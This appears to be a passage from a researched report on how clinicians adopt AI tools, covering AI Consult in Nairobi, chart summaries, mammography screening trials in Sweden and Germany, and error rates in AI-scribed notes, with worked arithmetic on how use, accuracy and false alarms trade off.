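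Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians and warned that AI mistakes can cost doctors time (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The best models they tested would cut the expected editing by 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The researchers estimated this by comparing the models' drafts with replies that experts had written, and they think larger gains will require drafts that match each clinician's own style.

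Later evidence is consistent with the early pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. It describes low use, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden.

### A trial of chart summaries

A 2026 trial tested a closely related tool, which summarises a patient's record before a visit. UCLA researchers randomly assigned 284 outpatient physicians to the summaries or to usual care for 90 days, according to the trial's registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that physicians interacted with 14.2% of the 74,474 summaries the software wrote. The share fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third.

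The summaries saved 1.2 seconds per encounter. If all of that time came from the summaries that physicians opened, each one saved about eight seconds (1.2 ÷ 0.142). Physicians with the tool still rated their workload 27 points lower on the 400-point scale that the UCLA scribe trial also used, and their burnout scores improved slightly. However, 57.1% of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations.

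The trial complicates the explanation that scribes spread because they ease mental effort. The summaries eased it too, yet their use halved in three months. Yesil Science attributes the decline to distrust, because a physician who doubts a summary has to go back to the chart, so the summary saves no time. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it by varying the summaries' accuracy. Some physicians may have skipped summaries of patients they knew well.

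Clinicians also overestimate how much time AI drafts save. In a study of AI-drafted discharge summaries, the documents that hospitals write when a patient goes home, more than 65% of clinicians thought they saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The measured average saving was 2.9 minutes, which was not statistically significant, according to TechTarget, a technology news site. People may keep using a tool because they believe it is faster, at least until they see the measured times.

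### A second opinion on every visit

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health in Nairobi, is the main counterexample to the idea that clinicians use AI to save time. It uses a language model to look for mistakes in the notes and decisions that clinicians enter into the EHR. Penda runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around the city, where clinical officers treat most of the patients. These officers study for three years and then work for a year under supervision. They may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask.

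In the first version, from February 2024, a clinical officer had to click a button to ask for advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers 258,106 visits over eight months of that year. Clinicians consulted the tool in 21.7% of those visits, and the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%. The researchers warned that a tool clinicians have to ask for advice will miss the cases where they are wrongly confident. The same problem kept American cardiologists from opening prediction software for heart pumps.

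Penda therefore rebuilt the tool so that it runs without a request. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the EHR sends the record so far to the model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

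| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | A possible danger to the patient | A pop-up window | Read and acknowledge it, then change the decision or keep it |

Penda settled most of these details by trial and error. It first planned to check the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. An early design showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. With the green tick, they knew they could carry on.

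Penda chose GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, partly for its speed. Slower models reason at greater length, but even good advice would have been useless if it came too late. In live clinics, GPT-4o's responses still slowed badly when many clinicians used the tool at the same time. Pre-launch testing had not shown this, and Penda's staff found it by watching clinicians work. After the engineers rewrote part of the code, responses took less than three seconds on average.

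They also had to decide what should trigger a red alert. The model initially raised one whenever the patient's history was incomplete. These alerts were reasonable, but taking such full histories would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, still triggered a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis.

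### Fewer errors and longer visits

Penda randomly chose about half of its clinicians in each of 15 clinics to use the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The study compares nearly 40,000 visits by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The software ran silently for the clinicians without it, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing whether the clinician had AI Consult. In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

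With AI Consult, clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to a patient, about a quarter more than the 13.0 minutes without it. The two groups spent similar amounts of time on visits where the software ran only a few checks, but the gap widened as the number of checks grew. This suggests that clinicians spent the extra minutes responding to advice.

At 3.4 extra minutes per visit, clinicians spent about an extra hour over 18 visits for each diagnostic error avoided, and they also avoided at least one treatment error in that time. This estimate is rough because it applies a difference between medians to every visit. Many clinics would accept the extra time if the errors were serious, but a clinic with a full waiting room might not, because it would have to see fewer patients or hire more staff.

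Some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). A clinician who examined a child's chest but did not write it down would have looked careless to the raters, and the tool prompts clinicians to write things down. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately. Penda and OpenAI employees conducted the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

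Among patients Penda reached eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about the tool thought it had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. One complained that it "takes much time" because it requires adequate documentation. About a third of the clinicians with the tool did not answer, and they may have liked it less.

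### What active rollout changed

Automatic advice alone changed little. In February 2025, when clinicians had been trained but had received no further encouragement, those with AI Consult made only 4% fewer treatment errors and 6% fewer diagnostic errors, and both differences could be due to chance. Penda also tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who saw the warnings behaved much like those who did not.

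From March, Penda had respected colleagues in each clinic explain the tool and coach others. Managers tracked who acted on the warnings, and each clinician received a left-in-red score and a ranking against peers. Penda also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

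The campaign also changed the workflow. Some clinicians had been writing up visits after the patient had left to collect medicines, too late for a warning to help. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a big change for some of them. This reversed the usual advice to fit the tool to the work, but Penda had already done a great deal to adapt the tool before it asked clinicians to move the one step on which the tool depended.

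Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for much of the stronger effect in the main period, but its contribution is hard to separate from that of other changes. Penda was still fixing the software in February, and red alerts did not always appear at first. In one case from that period, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult recommended giving oxygen, and nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings. Clinicians may also have needed a few weeks to get used to the tool, with or without coaching.

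Ranking clinicians by how often they clear red warnings is risky, because they can turn a warning green just by rewording a note. Still, the share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and did not fall without it. Clinicians had not yet seen any advice on the visit at that first check, so they seem to have learned to avoid the mistakes, or at least to record what the tool looks for. However, the tenth of clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse towards the end.

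### The randomised trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial of an almost identical version of AI Consult, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, which included symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

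Failures occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the estimate ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

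The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which would be a very large effect for any form of advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated the notes of clinicians with AI Consult higher than those of clinicians without it. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the trial found no improvement in care for the conditions it examined separately, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for a fever or treated high blood pressure. The panel's ratings may therefore reflect better records more than better treatment.

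The tool added much less time than before. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although the distribution shifted slightly toward longer consultations with the tool. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so clinicians may have spent less time responding to it. Some had already used the tool for weeks and may have learned to avoid warnings. The two studies may also have timed visits differently. The 3.4 minutes are therefore better treated as the time the tool added during a vigorous campaign than as a fixed amount.

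Clinicians in the trial still followed much of the advice. Of 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

### Why clinicians put up with some slow tools

Neither AI Consult nor the UCLA chart summaries saved time, but clinicians were much more willing to recommend AI Consult. They gave it a net score of 78 and the summaries a score of −22. The score is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of detractors, so it runs from −100 to 100.

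Automatic delivery cannot fully explain the difference. Summaries and drafted replies also appear without a request, and physicians do not use most of them. Penda's warnings appeared automatically throughout February 2025 and changed little.

A more convincing difference is what the tool adds. A draft reply or chart summary does a job the clinician can already do, so its value lies in saving time and effort, and little of that value remains if checking it takes up the time saved. AI Consult offers a second opinion, which a clinical officer working alone cannot produce. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A tool that helps in this way can be worth using even if it takes a few extra minutes.

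Alerts also take less checking than summaries. An alert points to one thing, such as a missing temperature or an unnecessary antibiotic, and the clinician can check it in a minute. To check a summary, a physician has to reread the chart that the summary was supposed to replace. AI Consult also took up time mainly in visits where it flagged a problem, whereas clinicians have to glance at even the drafts they don't want.

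Employers also influence whether clinicians use a tool. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge red alerts, and in the first study their managers could see who ignored them, so some of the use reflects the organisation's wishes as much as the clinicians' own. Penda pays its staff to see patients and had made quality a priority for years, so it could decide to accept longer visits.

These explanations are hard to separate because the tools did different jobs, in different countries, for staff with different training. A specialist in Los Angeles with colleagues nearby might find AI Consult as dispensable as the summaries. The experience of clinicians in Nairobi suggests that a slow tool has to be seldom wrong, even if its advice is often unnecessary. Njeri finds AI Consult's recommendations helpful about half the time and accepts the unnecessary ones, and she says they are seldom wrong. The UCLA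 physicians who worried about wrong information had a reason to stop reading the summaries.

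## Can a faster but less accurate tool do patients more good?

AI Consult was slow, but clinicians in Nairobi valued it partly because it was seldom wrong. Hospitals may also have to choose between a very accurate tool that doctors rarely open and a quicker, less accurate one that they use all day. The quicker tool can help more patients because doctors use it more, but only under certain conditions. The most important is that clinicians do better with the tool than without it.

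### How use and accuracy combine

The good a tool does is the product of three numbers:

benefit = eligible cases × use rate × effect per use

The effect per use is the average difference the tool makes each time a clinician uses it. For a tool that helps detect a disease, this is the clinicians' sensitivity with the tool minus their sensitivity without it.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients who have a disease, and clinicians detect 75% of them, or 750, without AI. That rate is realistic for cancer screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's mammography programme detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two radiologists read each examination. With Tool A, clinicians detect 95%, but it is slow, so they use it for only 20% of patients. With Tool B, they detect 88%, and because it is fast, they use it for 80%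 of patients. Assume for now that neither tool changes the number of false alarms.

Tool A: 200 × 0.95 + 800 × 0.75 = 790 patients found

Tool B: 800 × 0.88 + 200 × 0.75 = 854 patients found

Tool B finds 64 more patients than Tool A, although it finds 13 extra patients per 100 uses, against 20 for Tool A. With Tool A's use rate at 20%, Tool B finds more patients overall once its own use rate passes about 31% (0.20 × 20 ÷ 13).

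That threshold rises quickly as Tool B gets less accurate. To match Tool A, clinicians would have to use Tool B for 40% of patients if its sensitivity were 85%, for 80% of patients if it were 80%, and for every patient if it were 79%. Tool A could also match Tool B without becoming more accurate if clinicians used it for 52% of patients. The developer of Tool A should therefore find out why clinicians leave it off before trying to raise its sensitivity.

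If Tool B were worse than the clinicians, wider use would do more harm. If its sensitivity were 70%, a use rate of 20% would reduce the number of patients found from 750 to 740, and a use rate of 80% would reduce it to 710.

The one exception is when a faster tool lets clinicians see more ill patients. Suppose they have time to see only 900 of the 1,000 ill patients and, without the tool, find 675 cases. With a tool that has a sensitivity of 70% and lets them see all 1,000, they would find 700. They would find 70 cases among the additional 100 patients, but 45 fewer among the 900 they would have seen anyway. The gain also depends on the hospital using the saved time to see more patients.

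### What the example assumes

The comparison between the two tools depends on several assumptions, and some of them are likely to be wrong in practice.

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The sensitivities describe clinicians using the tool, not the software alone | If clinicians reject half of Tool B's correct extra findings, it adds 52 patients instead of 104 |
| Clinicians use each tool on a random mix of patients | Tool A could win if clinicians save it for difficult cases |
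| Clinicians still detect 75% when they work without the tool | They may lose skill if they rely on Tool B most of the time |
| Use rates stay the same | Use may fall, as it did with the chart summaries at UCLA |
| Every patient found benefits equally | Tool B could miss mainly the most dangerous cases |
| Both tools cause the same number of false alarms | A tool with more false alarms could do more harm than good |
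| Staff can follow up everyone the tool flags | Extra findings may help nobody |

The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose clinicians open Tool A only for the 200 hardest cases, of which they would detect 40% unaided. Since they detect 750 patients overall without a tool, they must detect 670 of the other 800. With Tool A they would find 190 + 670 = 860 patients, slightly more than with Tool B. This estimate is optimistic, because Tool A's sensitivity would probably be lower on hard cases too. Still, a low use rate isn't necessarily a problem if clinicians are good at choosing when to use the tool.

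### Weighing false alarms

Suppose the 1,000 ill patients are among 10,000 people tested, and clinicians alone raise false alarms for 5% of the 9,000 who are well, or 450 people. Tool A leaves that rate unchanged. Tool B doubles it to 10% whenever clinicians use it, for a total of 810 false alarms. Tool B finds 64 more ill patients than Tool A but raises 360 more false alarms, or between five and six for each extra ill patient found.

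Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a false alarm is. Net benefit is a measure that puts both on one scale. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts depression after childbirth, gives the formula:

net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested, and p is the threshold probability, the level of risk above which a clinician would treat. A clinician who would treat anyone with at least a 10% risk is in effect willing to treat nine well people to reach one ill person, so each false alarm subtracts one ninth of the benefit of finding one ill person. At a threshold of 20%, each subtracts a quarter. The table multiplies net benefit by 10,000 to express it as a number of patients.

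| | Ill patients found | False alarms | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 750 | 450 | 700 | 638 |
| Tool A | 790 | 450 | 740 | 678 |
| Tool B, with more false alarms | 854 | 810 | 764 | 652 |

Tool B is better at a threshold of 10%, Tool A is better at 20%, and they are equal at about 15%. If a false alarm leads to a blood test, the threshold is likely to be low, which favors the faster Tool B. If it leads to surgery, the threshold is higher. The calculation may overstate Tool B's benefit, because clinicians who have to deal with twice as many false alarms may not keep using it for 80% of their patients.

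A hospital can estimate the threshold by comparing the benefit of acting on a correct prediction with the cost of acting on a wrong one. *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) examines a planned programme at Stanford Hospital. A model would estimate each new patient's risk of dying within a year, and doctors would talk to those at high risk about the care they want (advance care planning). Based on an earlier trial, a conversation with a suitable patient would save $8,472 in health spending over six months, while an unnecessary one would cost $3,324. These figures imply that a conversation is worthwhile if the chance that the patient is suitable exceeds 3,324 ÷ (3,324 + 8,472), or about 28%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that spending is only a stand-in for the real aim of matching care to patients' wishes.

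*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning models that predict risk in heart surgery, found that few studies reported net benefit. The newer models are often better than the established risk score at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but in a large comparison that reported net benefit, their advantage on that measure was modest.

### When staff cannot follow up every flag

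The calculations so far assume that everyone the clinicians flag gets further care. Suppose instead that the hospital has only 600 follow-up appointments and gives them out in order of arrival. If false alarms are equal with and without the tools, clinicians alone flag 1,200 people, of whom 750 are ill, so about 375 ill patients get an appointment, compared with 382 with Tool A and 393 with Tool B. Tool B's lead over Tool A shrinks from 64 patients to 11.

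If Tool B also causes the extra false alarms, only 308 ill patients get an appointment, far fewer than with no tool. When appointments are scarce, a well person who takes one may keep an ill person from getting it. Specificity can then matter more than sensitivity or speed, unless staff can put the most urgent patients first.

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, adapted net benefit to this problem by defining realised net benefit, the benefit a hospital can achieve with its actual resources. In one example, a hypothetical model recommends patients for intensive care in a hospital with three free beds. If the model has already identified three patients who need those beds, correctly identifying a fourth helps nobody. The hospital could recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk, but each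 false alarm would then do more harm. A hospital can calculate these effects before it shows anyone the model's output.

Jung and colleagues simulated such limits for the Stanford programme over 5,000 days, using the records of 178 patients and a palliative care nurse's judgement of which were suitable. The ward admitted about nine patients a day. If staff had time for one conversation a day, the programme achieved just under half of the benefit it would have had without limits. If they had time for five, it achieved almost all of it, because few days had more than three suitable patients.

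Other limits also reduced the benefit. It fell to just under three-quarters if 30% of suitable patients could not have the conversation for non-medical reasons, such as having declined before. It fell to 62.5% if a conversation took four days on average to complete, since many patients had gone home by then. Under conditions the researchers treated as typical (three conversations a day, two days to complete each, and 10% of patients ruled out), about two-thirds of the benefit remained. An outpatient service that completed half of the missed conversations raised this to 76%. Whatever the starting capacity, adding such a service did more good than making room for one more conversation a day on the ward, and neither change required a more accurate model.

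A more accurate model can even be the worse choice. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a sepsis warning system with records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients per shift but can check only some of them. They compared the second version of Epic's sepsis model with one they had trained themselves. Epic's model had the higher AUC (area under the curve), 0.826 against 0.806. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen well one.

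When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC led to timely treatment for 13% more patients with sepsis on average, and up to 23% more. It was better at ranking the patients near the top of the list, the only ones the assistant had time to check. AUC gives equal weight to the whole list, including patients nobody would check.

The benefit also depended on how many patients the hospital flagged. Fixed cut-offs like those hospitals often use lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit, either because they flagged too few patients to fill the assistant's time or because patients who did not need a check took the place of those who did. The simulation relies on a hospital clinician's estimates that the assistant would check 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others. Chan and colleagues had also trained their model on the hospital system's own records, which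 may have given it an advantage. The simulation therefore shows that the ranking of two models can reverse, but not how often it does.

Capacity limits make a tool's accuracy among the patients it ranks highest more important. For example, a health service cannot afford an MRI scan for every woman whose mammogram looks normal. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, that offered places only to women with normal mammograms whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that "early detection failure" was more than five times as common among those who did not get the scan. The comparison shows that MRI helped the women the software selected, but not how many fewer would have benefited if the software had been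 less accurate.

### Sweden: fewer readings and more cancers

Breast screening is the best place to test these ideas because researchers have measured both radiologists' work and the cancers they found. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Dropping the second reader would be a simple way to work faster but less accurately. An older analysis found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

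Lång and colleagues designed the MASAI trial to test whether AI could make most of those second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and for scores of 8 and above they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first looking without them.

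The scores separated women at high and low risk of cancer well. In an early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% of examinations needed two readers, and these contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 examinations, so a second reader would have had very little to find.

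Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the results for all the women. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 versus 109,692). They found 338 cancers with AI (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without (5.0 per 1,000). The share of women with false alarms was almost the same in both groups.

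Finding more cancers at screening does not prove a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one, and they tend to have a worse outlook. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

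The trial showed non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The rest of the extra cancers may include some that the next round of screening would have caught and some that would never have caused harm. Of the extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue, but about half of these were high-grade, the kind more likely to become dangerous.

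Lång and colleagues counted readings instead of timing them. They estimated that the fewer readings in the early analysis would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, assuming 50 readings an hour. The real saving is smaller if radiologists take longer over a mammogram that no colleague will check. Experienced radiologists at a single centre did all the reading, so results may differ in programmes with less experienced staff.

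The AI was part of the procedure, so clinicians did not have to decide whether to open it. The software produced a score for more than 99% of examinations in the early analysis. The trial therefore measured the tool's effect per use when it was used for almost every examination, and shows little about what happens when radiologists can leave a tool off.

### Germany: radiologists could choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose between their usual software and a viewer made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

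The viewer had two AI features. One labelled examinations that looked clearly harmless as "normal" in the list of waiting cases. The other, a safety net, warned radiologists when they were about to pass an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, but only after they had read it themselves.

At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 56% of the women, and radiologists used it in about 40% of individual readings. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the viewer and 5.7 when neither did. With the viewer, they called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without it).

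The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. In the AI group, radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations the software had labelled normal.

The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer in a way the researchers had not expected. Some read the "normal" examinations one after another in the viewer, which had a separate list for quick reading, then switched back to their usual software for the rest. One reason was that the viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. Another was that radiologists discuss suspicious cases in a meeting, and their notes did not display properly across programs.

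As a result, the women in the AI group were less likely to have cancer to begin with. Without adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, and radiologists recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 against 38.4). The reported advantage therefore depends heavily on the adjustment. It held up in several checks by Eisemann and colleagues, including a placebo analysis that found almost no effect where none should exist. A randomised trial would still be more reliable.

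The German radiologists tended to use the tool where it made reading quicker, and left it off for some of the suspicious cases where its safety net could have helped most, so we can't assume that clinicians use a tool on a random mix of patients. The estimated benefit was one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, or about 260 among the women in the AI group. If the effect had been the same for the other 201,079 women, using the tool for all of them would have found about 200 more, though the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 340. A better zoom function might have recovered some of those cancers without any improvement in the AI.

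In PRAIM, radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination labelled "normal" and 30 seconds to read one without a label. Harmless examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time readings outside the AI viewer, so the study does not show how much time the label saved.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, though nobody tried this. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in examinations the software had called normal, but would still have found the 204 that the safety net added.

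More of the additional cancers were in situ in Germany than in Sweden. In Germany, in situ cancers accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. Only the interval cancers, which the researchers planned to study over two to three years, can show how much women gained from the earlier diagnoses.

### How much accuracy would anyone give up?

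Other programmes have also reported reducing their workload without detecting fewer cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* summarises two of them and notes that the gains depend on the tool and how a programme uses it.

| Study | Comparison with standard double reading | Reading workload | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
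| MASAI, Sweden | AI decides between one and two readers; randomised | 44.2% fewer readings | 6.4 per 1,000, against 5.0 | 8% more, possibly chance |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two readers who can choose to use AI; not randomised | Not compared | 6.7 per 1,000, against 5.7 | 2.5% fewer, possibly chance |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | AI and one radiologist | One human reader instead of two | 4% more | 4% fewer |
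| Capital Region, Denmark | AI-assisted reading | 33.5% less | 1 more per 1,000 | 20.5% fewer |

The tools in these programmes resemble Tool B in that they saved time and radiologists used them widely, but no programme had to accept lower accuracy or give up a more accurate Tool A in exchange. The programmes support the view that saving time can drive adoption when quality is at least as good as before. They give no reason to think that patients or doctors would accept lower accuracy, which most respondents in the choice experiments refused.

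When the MASAI researchers set the trial's non-inferiority margin, they explicitly weighed radiologists' workload against interval cancers and decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women screened at the control group's rate. The trial found fewer interval cancers with AI, but its confidence interval still allows for an increase of 18%, or about 32 per 100,000. If the rate had been 10% higher with AI and the confidence interval narrow enough, the researchers could still have called the method non-inferior. Health services would then have had to decide whether 44% fewer readings were worth about 18 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

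A much larger trial, EDITH, may narrow that range. The NHS has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will cost £10 million and last three years. The trial's stated purpose is to assess whether AI can improve early detection.

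## What can go wrong when saving time becomes the aim?

In the Swedish screening trial, the software removed readings by a second radiologist that would have found almost nothing. An AI scribe saves time in a riskier way, because the doctor can save more by reading the draft less carefully. In the earlier example, the doctor spends 150 seconds checking each note and still saves 70 seconds. Halving the checking time would raise the saving to 145 seconds per note. Over 20 notes, the total saving would rise from 23 minutes to 48.

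Time-in-note can fall because the drafts get better or because the doctor stops reading them properly, so a hospital that judges a scribe by that measure alone rewards careless checking as much as better software. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research on older speech-recognition software in which human review cut the share of notes with significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

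### How often AI-written notes are wrong

At UC Davis, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of the rated drafts left something out, 11.5% contained invented statements, and 9.3% garbled something from the conversation, such as whose medicine it was. In 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. At that rate, a doctor who writes 20 notes a day with a scribe would see about one such draft a day. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes.

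Physicians left 14.9% of notes unedited, according to the vendor's figures for 960 of them. If physicians were just as likely to leave a draft unedited when it contained a serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with one. The true number is probably lower, since good drafts need less editing, but the pilot did not measure it.

Error rates per sentence can make notes with errors seem rarer than they are. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 sentences that found hallucinations in 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If hallucinations occurred at random, a 20-sentence note would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853²⁰).

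The most detailed audit is *One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and two other AI reviewers tried to refute each important one. At least one of these errors survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes documented physical examinations for telephone consultations. Errors in allergies and medicines were also common. Some notes contained invented patient identities, which might not happen with a scribe connected to the EHR. When invented identities and dates were excluded, 24.8% of the notes had an error.

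Fox and colleagues then repeated part of the review with a more lenient instruction, and the reviewer confirmed 79.0% of the suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error. Two clinicians agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they checked, so the strict count is unlikely to consist of false alarms. But it leaves out real mistakes that the reviewers considered too minor or debatable. A hospital cannot compare two vendors' error rates without knowing how each vendor counted.

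Studies comparing AI scribes' notes with clinicians' notes have reached different results. In a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged visits, and 30 raters scored them without knowing which was which. The clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The recordings were difficult, with accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masked speakers in one, according to NEJM Clinician, a journal digest. The raters also saw unedited AI drafts, which a doctor would normally correct. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes averaged 37 points out of 40, while the clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 35.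 The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. A doctor can find a false sentence by reading the draft, but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing. Remembering is harder if the doctor finishes the notes in the evening. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI checkers, too, could verify what a note contained but performed close to chance at spotting what it left out.

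### What wrong advice does to good clinicians

Automation bias can also affect diagnosis. The clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

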